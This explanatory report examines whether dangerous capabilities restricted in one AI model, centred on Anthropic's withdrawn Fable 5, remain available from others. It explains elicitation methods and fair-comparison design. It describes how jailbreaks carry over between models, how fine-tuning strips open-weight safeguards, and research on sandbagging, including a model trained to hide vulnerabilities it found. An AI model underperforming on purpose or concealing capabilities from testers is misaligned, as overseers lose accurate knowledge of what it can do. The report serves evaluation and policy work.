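# Whether a dangerous capability restricted in one AI model remains available in others

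## What does it mean to restrict a capability in one model?

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it, to comply with a US government order. The order followed a report of a way around the model's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. After the withdrawal, Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do the same thing.

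Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at some kinds of biology, that their developers restrict some of what the models can do. Governments have started to intervene as well. But several companies build strong models, and a restriction on one model doesn't affect the others. The protection it provides therefore depends on what people can get elsewhere. This is hard to establish, partly because "other models can do it too" can mean quite different things.

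### Capability and willingness

Capability here means what a model can do when someone makes full use of it and it does not refuse. Willingness means what the model will do when a user asks. A refusal is evidence only about willingness. A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may be very good or very bad at writing them, and the refusal looks the same either way.

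Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published at launch, describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 unless its safeguards trigger. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, then writes the answers, so the scores are about the same as Opus 4.8's. Testing only Fable 5 on hacking tasks would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8's ability.

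Safeguards can also distort ordinary benchmark rankings. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the September successor, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. On a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened, so those zeros reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

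A safeguard can also be hidden from the user. According to the first version of the system card, highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models less effective without telling the user, rather than have the model refuse the request or hand it to another model. This would affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic. A poor answer on those topics would therefore not have shown that the model was incapable of a better one. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the document and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

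Testers switch off a restricted model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic ran many of its own tests for dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards against harmful requests. This helps a lot, but Anthropic found that even this version had some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of sensitive tasks, though it judged that the effect did not change its conclusions. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the model showed in the test and what it could have done. In a comparison, the reference model is the restricted model with its safeguards off, and the comparison models are the others that a user could turn to instead.

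### The kinds of restriction

A restriction is any step that keeps a capability from some or all users. A safeguard is a restriction that stops a model from providing a capability it has. Most restrictions leave the capability in the model.

The bluntest option is to withhold the model. According to Anthropic's June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Withholding a model keeps the public from using it, but somebody could still steal the weights. Anthropic conceded that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state attacker might have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

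Limiting a capability to vetted users is a looser form of withholding. By November 2026 organizations could apply for Mythos through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved users get the relevant capability nearly in full, so the restriction is about as effective as the vetting. Other users can get partial access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use the model's bug-finding ability for defense through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

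In refusal training, the developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests. Everyone keeps access to the model, and its knowledge stays in the weights. Because that knowledge remains, bypasses are possible. A bypass, also called a jailbreak, is a way of asking that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and stop the main model from answering when a request or an answer looks dangerous. They make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. It is meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past the classifier is still making harmless requests, some distance from the dangerous ones. As a result, the model also turns away a good deal of legitimate work.

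In Anthropic's own apps, a request blocked on Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Programmers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. When Opus 4.8 takes over, the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. There may be no difference for a routine security question, but there could be a large one for a long and difficult attack.

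Classifiers are also easy to adjust, so the restrictions change over time, and a statement that Fable "blocks" some activity needs a date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. In September, Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, while requests to write exploits for them still went to an Opus model.

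Developers can also try to keep the capability out of the weights. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or attempt "unlearning," which alters a trained model to suppress what it has learned. Filtering looks more effective. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of the unwanted knowledge during training, which made the knowledge considerably harder to restore than filtering alone did. Those models had at most a billion parameters, very few by current standards, and the experiments used medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous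 knowledge, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the largest models.

Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but Casper and colleagues found it much less successful with narrow topics or with general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody has shown that it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which rely on largely the same knowledge. This is a serious gap because hacking is the capability that prompted the Fable 5 order.

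Unlike the other limits, those built in during training remain in place for vetted customers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic held back the 5.2 models' gains in certain skills useful for building AI, leaving the models roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 in those skills. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so even approved Mythos customers do not get those gains.

Finally, a government can restrict access by legal order. An order on June 12 barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that its other models were unaffected. Such an order can therefore cut off many more users than it names without restricting any other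 model.

### Why safeguards do not hold on open-weight models

Vetting and classifiers both depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls and receiving users' requests there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model privately.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its protection. A classifier is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but further training can weaken refusals just as it can teach new skills. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the job burdensome. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could modify all 21 of the leading open-weight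 models they tested to get past the safeguards.

Filtering the training data holds up better here because the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. The attacker has to teach it the missing material, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding good enough data may become the main obstacle. An attacker could still overcome it.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, it went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer cannot monitor for misuse on machines it does not run, either. When assessing what determined people can access, it therefore makes sense to count an open-weight model's full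 capability, whatever safeguards it was released with.

### Three claims that people confuse

Suppose a restaurant takes its fish soup off the menu, and somebody says that this is pointless because people will get the soup anyway. That could mean:

1. Other models can produce the same result. The restaurant across the street also serves fish soup.
2. A method of elicitation that works on one model works on another. A regular guest knows how to talk the waiter into an off-menu bowl, and the same talk works on the waiter across the street.
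3. The capability passes from the restricted model into another. A cook from across the street orders the soup every night until she can make it herself.

The main way to copy a capability from one AI model to another is distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's outputs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had previously identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude models, and it gave Fable 5 classifiers to detect such attempts.

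Any of these can be true while the others are false. A bypass developed for Fable 5 might work on a much weaker model, but that model would still produce a useless exploit because it lacks the capability. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the flaws in question without any bypass, so it hardly mattered whether the bypass worked on them. Two models can also share a capability without one having learned it from the other, since two companies with similar methods and data may develop it independently.

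Each of these claims needs different evidence. To show that other models can produce the same result, a tester gives them the same task. To show that a method also works on other models, the tester applies it to each of them. To show that a capability passed from one model to another, the tester needs evidence about how the second model was trained, or an experiment that trains a model on the first one's answers and measures what it gains.

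### How much "the same result" can mean

The claim that other models can produce the same result comes in different strengths, and people slide between them easily.

The weakest form of the claim that a restricted capability remains available elsewhere is that another model can produce the same single output. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 was strongest on this point. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report that led to the order. This result is useful, but it shows little about the models in general, because a task that every model can do doesn't show which is most capable.

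A stronger version of the claim is that another model can do the same kind of task across many cases. Whether that is true is a matter of degree. In a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%, as Help Net Security reports from Anthropic's figures. Both models can clearly do this kind of work, but Mythos is better at it. Anthropic also passed on a security firm's report that all the other frontier models the firm tested missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. At least one of those models therefore caught each of the other five in six. The firm is unnamed and the figure comes from a product launch, so it is weak evidence.

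The strongest version of the claim that a restricted capability remains available elsewhere is that another model can do the whole task with similar cost, user skill and reliability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A model that took a week to produce the same exploit, needed an expert to correct it, and succeeded in one attempt out of twenty would match the output but be a much worse tool for an attacker with little money and no expert.

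Anthropic said in the same post that much weaker models reproduced what Fable 5 had done and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Both statements can be true, because reproducing what Fable 5 did takes less capability than matching Mythos 5. Both also benefit a company that wants its public model back on sale and its restricted one to look unmatched, which is a reason to want outside measurements of each.

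Anthropic uses the term "capability gain" for how far an output takes a user beyond what existing tools already provide. (Marginal risk, a related term in policy debates, is the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it.) The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since a strong model may offer a large gain over a search engine and hardly any over competing models. When Anthropic explained at the launch how its models might help malicious actors, it described help they could not get from other sources, such as search engines. Three weeks later, it proposed a scale for rating bypasses that explicitly counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools.

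### Available to whom?

In June Anthropic called the capability in the report "widely available from other models" and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Whether a capability is available depends on who wants to use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organizations could use it. A security team at one of them had access to its capabilities, but a hospital in France did not, and a criminal could get access only through theft, deception or somebody else's carelessness.

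Evaluators need to test another model with its safeguards off to learn whether it has a capability, and test the public version with safeguards on to learn whether ordinary users can get that capability from it. A model that could write an exploit but reliably refuses to is no help to most people, though it may help the few who can get past the refusal. People with the skill to modify open-weight models can remove the refusals, but running a large model takes hardware that casual users don't own. Restricting a capability in one model can therefore do almost nothing to stop a well-equipped group and still keep the capability from nearly everyone else.

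## How do testers find out what a model can do, and do their methods carry over to other models?

To show that a model has a capability, testers only have to get it to do the task. Showing that a model lacks the capability is much harder, because somebody else might find a better way to ask. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model can't do the task or the testers failed to bring out its full ability. Testers who work hard on the restricted model but test its competitors only briefly will underestimate the competitors and make the restriction look more useful than it is.

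METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for elicitation in March 2024 (METR, 2024). It recommended that testers aim for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, not just what it does as delivered. Someone who steals or downloads a model can retrain it, and the users of a popular model will try many ways of asking. A developer could also have tuned the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying ability. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

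The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the British government's testers work. It cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of evaluators, also treats elicitation experiments as part of an evaluation.

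### What testers do, step by step

The developer first gives testers a version of the restricted model that does not refuse requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. METR classes refusals on ethical grounds as "spurious" failures, meaning that they are easy to fix and unrelated to capability. Testers therefore depend on the developer, which has to set aside staff time to help them and trust them not to leak anything. Even this version may perform slightly below its full ability, as Anthropic found with its own.

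The next method is to write better instructions. METR lists several silly ways in which models fail, such as claiming they can't use the internet when they can, doing half the task and suggesting that somebody else finish it, or waiting for approval from a person who isn't there. A sentence or two in the instructions often fixes these failures, and the tester needs only ordinary access to the model and some patience.

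Testers can also put worked examples in the prompt, which can help a lot. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, asked an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters to find vulnerabilities in short pieces of code. On the harder kinds, it found 71.2% with a plain instruction and 81.0% when the prompt included one solved example. A much smaller model went from 7.8% to 28.1%. But a prompt can give too much help for a fair test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translation, where it is reasonable to ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary supplies the capability being tested.

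Testers then give the model a harness, which is software that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR's minimum is room to reason before acting, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. The AI Security Institute also uses setups in which several copies of a model criticize each other's work. A harness rules out failures caused by poor equipment, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or a model doing long arithmetic directly instead of writing a program. Building one takes engineering time. METR expected AI companies to have significantly better harnesses than the basic ones it offered, so an outside tester may start at a disadvantage.

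Testers repeat each task to rule out bad luck. In the evaluation protocol that accompanied its guidelines, METR (2024) noted that results can vary widely between runs with identical prompts, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the answers. METR recommended spending at least twice as much on computing power as it would cost to pay a human to do the task, so that the model doesn't fail merely because its budget ran out. Testers need more repeats when the scores are close to each other or to the threshold that matters. They may also let the model produce several answers and keep the best one. This is realistic if an attacker could do the same, as he usually can with an exploit, because he can run it to see whether it works.

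The last and most powerful step is further training, or fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model to imitate correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that score well. Either method can break habits that instructions can't change. But testers need the model's weights or the developer's permission, and supervised fine-tuning also needs correct solutions, which are hard to get once a model is better than the available experts. Enough training can also teach the model things it couldn't do before. The test then measures what an attacker with the weights could train the model to do. This is the right thing to measure for an open-weight model, and OpenAI did so with gpt-oss.

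### When to stop

No amount of elicitation can prove that testers have found everything a model can do, so they need a rule for when to stop. METR's approach uses two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for the final test. Testers improve the setup on the practice tasks until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. In the final test, they still correct spurious failures, for instance by fixing a bug and rerunning the task. They don't correct "real" failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR puts failures in a separate category, "tradeoffs," when a fix would help with one task but hurt with others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to work faster might make it fail the next task.

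Testers have to read every final run in which the model fell short and write down why. METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers can overestimate the model by wrongly treating a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it by missing an easy fix.

METR's basic criterion for sufficient elicitation is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result. Ideally, a second team actually tries. This seems to be the most practical way to estimate the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in testing and what it could have done, since nobody can observe the latter directly. If the second team scores much higher, the gap was at least as large as the improvement. If it doesn't, both teams may still have missed the same thing.

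Even a good test that finds an open-weight model can't do something shows only that it couldn't with the methods available at the time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that harnesses and training methods might radically improve, which would make models that are already public much more dangerous.

Testers also have to repeat much of this work for each model. According to the AI Security Institute, current elicitation methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks." If testers carefully tune a setup for one model and then run it on five others, the comparison probably favors the first model, even though all six get the same setup.

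### Hiding a capability to see which methods find it

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so testers can't check whether an elicitation method found all of it. Researchers therefore test these methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden a capability. They know how well such a model can perform, and they measure how much of that performance each method recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could measure the full capability with the password, and then they tried to bring it out without the password. They used models with about seven billion parameters and four main tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. In a fifth task, a tiny model applied simple functions to a row of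 digits, which let the researchers hide a capability from the start of training.

Supervised fine-tuning worked surprisingly well. On tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the capability, however many the researchers used.

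Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code errors but did poorly on math, where the locked model's attempts succeeded so rarely that there was little to reinforce. This matters for dangerous capabilities because testers use reinforcement learning when they have no expert solutions to show the model.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a naturally occurring hidden capability may have a more complicated trigger than a password and may be harder to reach. In the tiny model, capabilities hidden from the start took two to four times as much data to recover as those hidden afterwards. The researchers also made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so the experiments are a poor test of how well prompting recovers hidden capabilities.

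In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare more methods, including worked examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

The October 2026 experiment by Finke and colleagues shows how much the best method depends on the model. All their models except the small one came from the same 35-billion-parameter original, so they started with the same ability. The table gives the share of the harder vulnerabilities that four of the models reported.

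| Model | Plain instruction | One solved example | Ten rounds of questioning | Brief training on a weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hiding nothing | 71.2% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 13.7% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Instructed to withhold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Trained to resist elicitation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The password-locked model seemed unable to do the task at all when given a plain instruction, but brief training restored most of the ability. The same training cut the original model's score from 71.2% to 23.5%. A tester who used only this method would have ranked the locked model far above the original, even though the two perform alike when the locked model gets the password. METR's advice to try several setups and keep each model's highest score avoids this error.

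The resistant model is more worrying. In its private reasoning, it still identified the vulnerabilities about as often as the original model did, but it concealed them in its answers. More training eventually broke the resistance, which had an advantage because the researchers had built it with most of the test methods in mind. The results are also fairly imprecise because there were only 51 hard test cases. Still, a tester who saw four scores near zero would reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

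### Models that hold back on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from inspectors. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, or a model could hold back to avoid restrictions. A developer could also cause this by mistake, by only hiding dangerous knowledge it meant to remove, or by training away open refusals but not quiet underperformance.

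Sandbagging distorts comparisons between models more than ordinary under-elicitation does, because it affects some models and not others. If the restricted model performs at its full ability and a competing model sandbags, the test will show a gap in ability that doesn't exist.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless given a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the testers. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers and could not train the models. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all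 three harmless models as sandbaggers.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing. But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

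To find out which models have a dangerous capability, testers don't need to know whether a model was hiding an ability or had failed to show it, as long as they get a score close to its full ability. The difficulty is choosing what to train the model on. Demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. So testers need good demonstrations of the kind of task on which the model may be holding back.

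The type of training also matters. Jang and colleagues found that some models trained to underperform kept doing so after reinforcement learning, but that supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored the capability.

Researchers made all of these models hold back, and Taylor and colleagues thought that even basic monitoring would probably catch models of late 2025 if they sandbagged. Not every low score is a sign of sandbagging. But the best remedy requires training access, which outside testers often lack for the closed models of competing companies, so low scores on those models deserve less confidence than low scores on open-weight ones.

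### Does a method that works on one model work on another?

Testers can measure how well methods carry over by making a table. They develop a bypass or other elicitation method on each model, then try every method on every model with the same requests and scoring. Each row represents the model on which they developed a method, and each column represents a model on which they tried it. An extra column shows how often each model does what the tester wants in response to a plain request.

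Here is an invented example with three models. Each number is how many of 100 requests succeeded.

| Method developed on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C | Plain request to the row's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 35 | 62 | 4 |
| Model B | 12 | 75 | 61 | 6 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | 64 | 62 |

The method developed on model A carried over to model B, where it raised the number of successes from 6 with a plain request to 35. On C, it succeeded 62 times, but so did the plain request, so the method added nothing there. The method developed on C beat the plain request by only two, so it hardly counts as a separate method. Carry-over can also run mostly in one direction, as A's method did much better on B than B's method did on A.

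Testers who left out the plain request would draw the wrong conclusion about both the bypass and the restriction on model A. Model C is the biggest problem for whoever restricted A, because people can get what they want from C without knowing any bypass. To measure capability, testers also have to check that the exploit runs or the answer is correct, not just count how often a model agrees to help.

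Researchers tend to think that when bypasses carry over, it is because models that learned from overlapping data in similar ways are likely to share weak points.

The security company 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting bypasses, scores a bypass's severity partly by whether it carries over to other models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* defines one part of the score as the number of vendors affected divided by the number evaluated, with a cap of five vendors. A bypass that works on models from three of five vendors gets 0.6 for this part, which makes up a quarter of the total score. A similar share for individual models counts for another 15%. The rest depends on how many subjects the bypass works for and how good the resulting answers are.

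The formula doesn't subtract what a plain request would have achieved. 0DIN partly accounts for this by requiring a bypass to work on at least one model other than those of xAI, Mistral and Cohere, which it found "too willing to bypass content policies." This rule excludes methods that work only on permissive models, but it doesn't correct the share of vendors counted as affected. Suppose testers try a bypass on models from five vendors, and it works on those of the three permissive vendors and one strict vendor. It could score four out of five, although it may have made a difference only on the strict vendor's model.

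0DIN also tests carry-over from older models to newer ones by running its catalog of known bypasses on each new release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls the Fable 5 count a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. 0DIN sells security testing, so it has an interest in showing that bypasses survive and that continued testing is needed.

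The drop from 130 to 91 is therefore better evidence of progress than the much larger drop to 11. Even the earlier figures are hard to interpret, because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. The counts also cover only known bypasses, which Anthropic may have learned to block one by one, and a new bypass might be more likely to succeed. They measure safeguards, so they don't show whether Fable 5 was more or less capable than the Opus models.

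### Why outsiders could not fully test Fable 5

Most independent evaluators of Fable 5 never got past the first step of elicitation, because they had access only to the public model, which refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. In June, the newsletter The Batch collected their experiences in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log but not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could attribute the weaker model's work to Fable 5.

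The evaluators dealt with this in different ways, and their results are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, included the answers from Opus 4.8, which had taken over about 8% of the tasks. Fable 5 ranked first with this blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score was nearly the same in both, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Neither science score measures Fable 5's own ability, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts questions that Fable 5 never got to answer as failures.

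Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried to separate the two models. Fable 5's safeguards had interfered with about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks it did alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, close to 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, but it covers only the subjects that the safeguards left alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

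The Batch argued that a test with the safeguards off wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would describe a model the public can't use. That is a fair point for someone choosing a model, but comparing dangerous capabilities requires that test, and the evaluators couldn't run it without access to Mythos 5. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the questions on biology and cybersecurity. The public tests therefore showed almost nothing about the capabilities Anthropic had restricted, and anyone comparing those capabilities with other models' had to rely on Anthropic's own measurements or on testers with special access.

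## What would a fair test of "other models can do it too" look like?

Testers who can run a restricted model with its safeguards off may still make a poor comparison with other models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new open-weight models with existing tools and other companies' models, and says that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. A fair comparison has to be able to support or refute the claim that other models can do it too, so testers have to make most of the important decisions before they see any results.

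### The design, step by step

Testers first write down the harmful outcome and who is trying to bring it about. For example, a small criminal group with one competent programmer, $5,000 and a week might want working exploits for newly disclosed software flaws. When OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) described a much stronger attacker, who had technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Testers who skip this step tend to measure whatever is easy to score, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about. Two models might do equally well on a multiple-choice security exam even though only one can write a working exploit.

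Next, testers choose comparison models that this user could obtain. The criminal group can download open-weight models and pay for public ones, but it can't easily get a model that a company offers only to vetted partners. If testers include that model, they may show that the capability exists elsewhere without showing that the group can get it. If they leave out a good open-weight model, they make the restriction look more effective than it is.

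A fair test needs to run the reference model with its safeguards off. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. Almost any model that answered would have beaten it, so a comparison with that version would have made the capability seem available in nearly every other model, even if it wasn't.

Each model should also be tested with the setup that elicits its best performance, even if that setup differs between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general office-style tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder tasks, a harness that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat the standard one for the Claude models, but not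 for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

The effect isn't always so large. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's success rate differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and developers charge for, so this difference could matter more than the success rate to a user with $5,000.

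Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't given the competing open-weight models the same additional training or tools as gpt-oss, and had therefore underestimated them. This was fairly harmless because they were arguing that gpt-oss added little to what people could already get, and underestimating the competitors made that harder to show. But the same omission would help a developer trying to show that its restricted model is uniquely dangerous.

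A fair test should match the total cost of running each model and the hours testers spend improving its setup. Otherwise, one model may do better only because testers spent more money or time on it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave each of three models 18 attempts at finding known flaws. The attempts cost about $61 on GPT-5.5 and $3.50 on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Equal numbers of attempts are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the criminal group has a fixed amount of money, which would buy about 17 times as many attempts on Kimi K2 as on GPT-5.5.

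A baseline run shows what the user could do without either model. Testers can run ordinary security tools alone, or put a weak older model in the same harness. Without this run, they can't tell how much of a success to credit to the model. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes a harness for finding vulnerabilities, reports that the harness found a flaw originally reported by Mythos while running on an open-weight model, at a cost of $1.39. That result reflects both the harness and the model. If a much weaker model had also found the flaw in that harness, restricting either of the stronger models would have provided very little protection.

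Testers also have to set the pass mark in advance. Suppose the comparison model finds the flaw in 70% of attempts but writes a working exploit in only 20%. Someone who chooses the pass mark afterwards can truthfully report either that the model can "do it too" or that it can't. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers publicly registered their intended claims, methods and rules for excluding tasks before they built the test.

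Starace's study shows why this is useful. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results contradicted this. He also had to report that he finished only 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs and switched off a reasoning mode he had planned to use. These departures weaken the study somewhat, but readers can see them.

Finally, the people who grade the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. A grader who expects the famous restricted model to be better may score its vague answers too generously. Removing the names may not be enough, because models have recognizable writing styles, so graders should see the answers in a common format. Two graders should also score some of the same answers to see how often they agree. Automatic grading can also be unreliable. David and Gervais scored answers by hand because their automatic checker could confirm a report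 about the wrong flaw and reject one that was close to the right answer. When the outcome is a working exploit, graders can run it in an isolated copy of the software, which requires much less judgment.

### The answer was already public

Once someone discloses a flaw, descriptions of it and the corrected code appear online, and later models may train on them. A model that has may remember the flaw without being able to find a new one. A test on famous flaws can therefore make every recent model look as good as the model that first found them.

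*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives its best validity rating only to AI studies that test and rule out alternative explanations, such as memorization, or otherwise address them. David and Gervais kept the models off the internet and left identifying details out of the instructions, which prevents a model from looking up the answer but not from remembering it from its training data.

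The best remedy is to use flaws that became public after all the models had finished training. Testers can also compare each model's scores on flaws from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If a comparison model matches the reference model on old flaws but does much worse on new ones, its score on the old flaws probably came from memorized answers. Memorized answers still matter if the user only wants exploits for old flaws, but a search engine may also supply those, which the baseline run should show.

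### The tester showed the model where to look

Finding a flaw in a large project is a different task from recognizing it in a file someone has already picked out. If the reference model searched the whole project and the comparison model got only the right file, the comparison model's success is weak evidence that it could replace the reference model.

David and Gervais deliberately gave their models the right file to test how hard the rest of the task was. It was still hard, and only six of 54 attempts produced a match, because some of the files had thousands of lines and a lot of suspicious-looking code. Even a success would not have shown that the model could find the right file itself. Their attempts with GPT-5.5 cost about $3.40 each. At that rate, one pass through a project of 1,000 files would cost around $3,400, and a flaw that the model finds only sometimes would require several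 passes. The criminal group would have spent most of its money on this search before it had an exploit.

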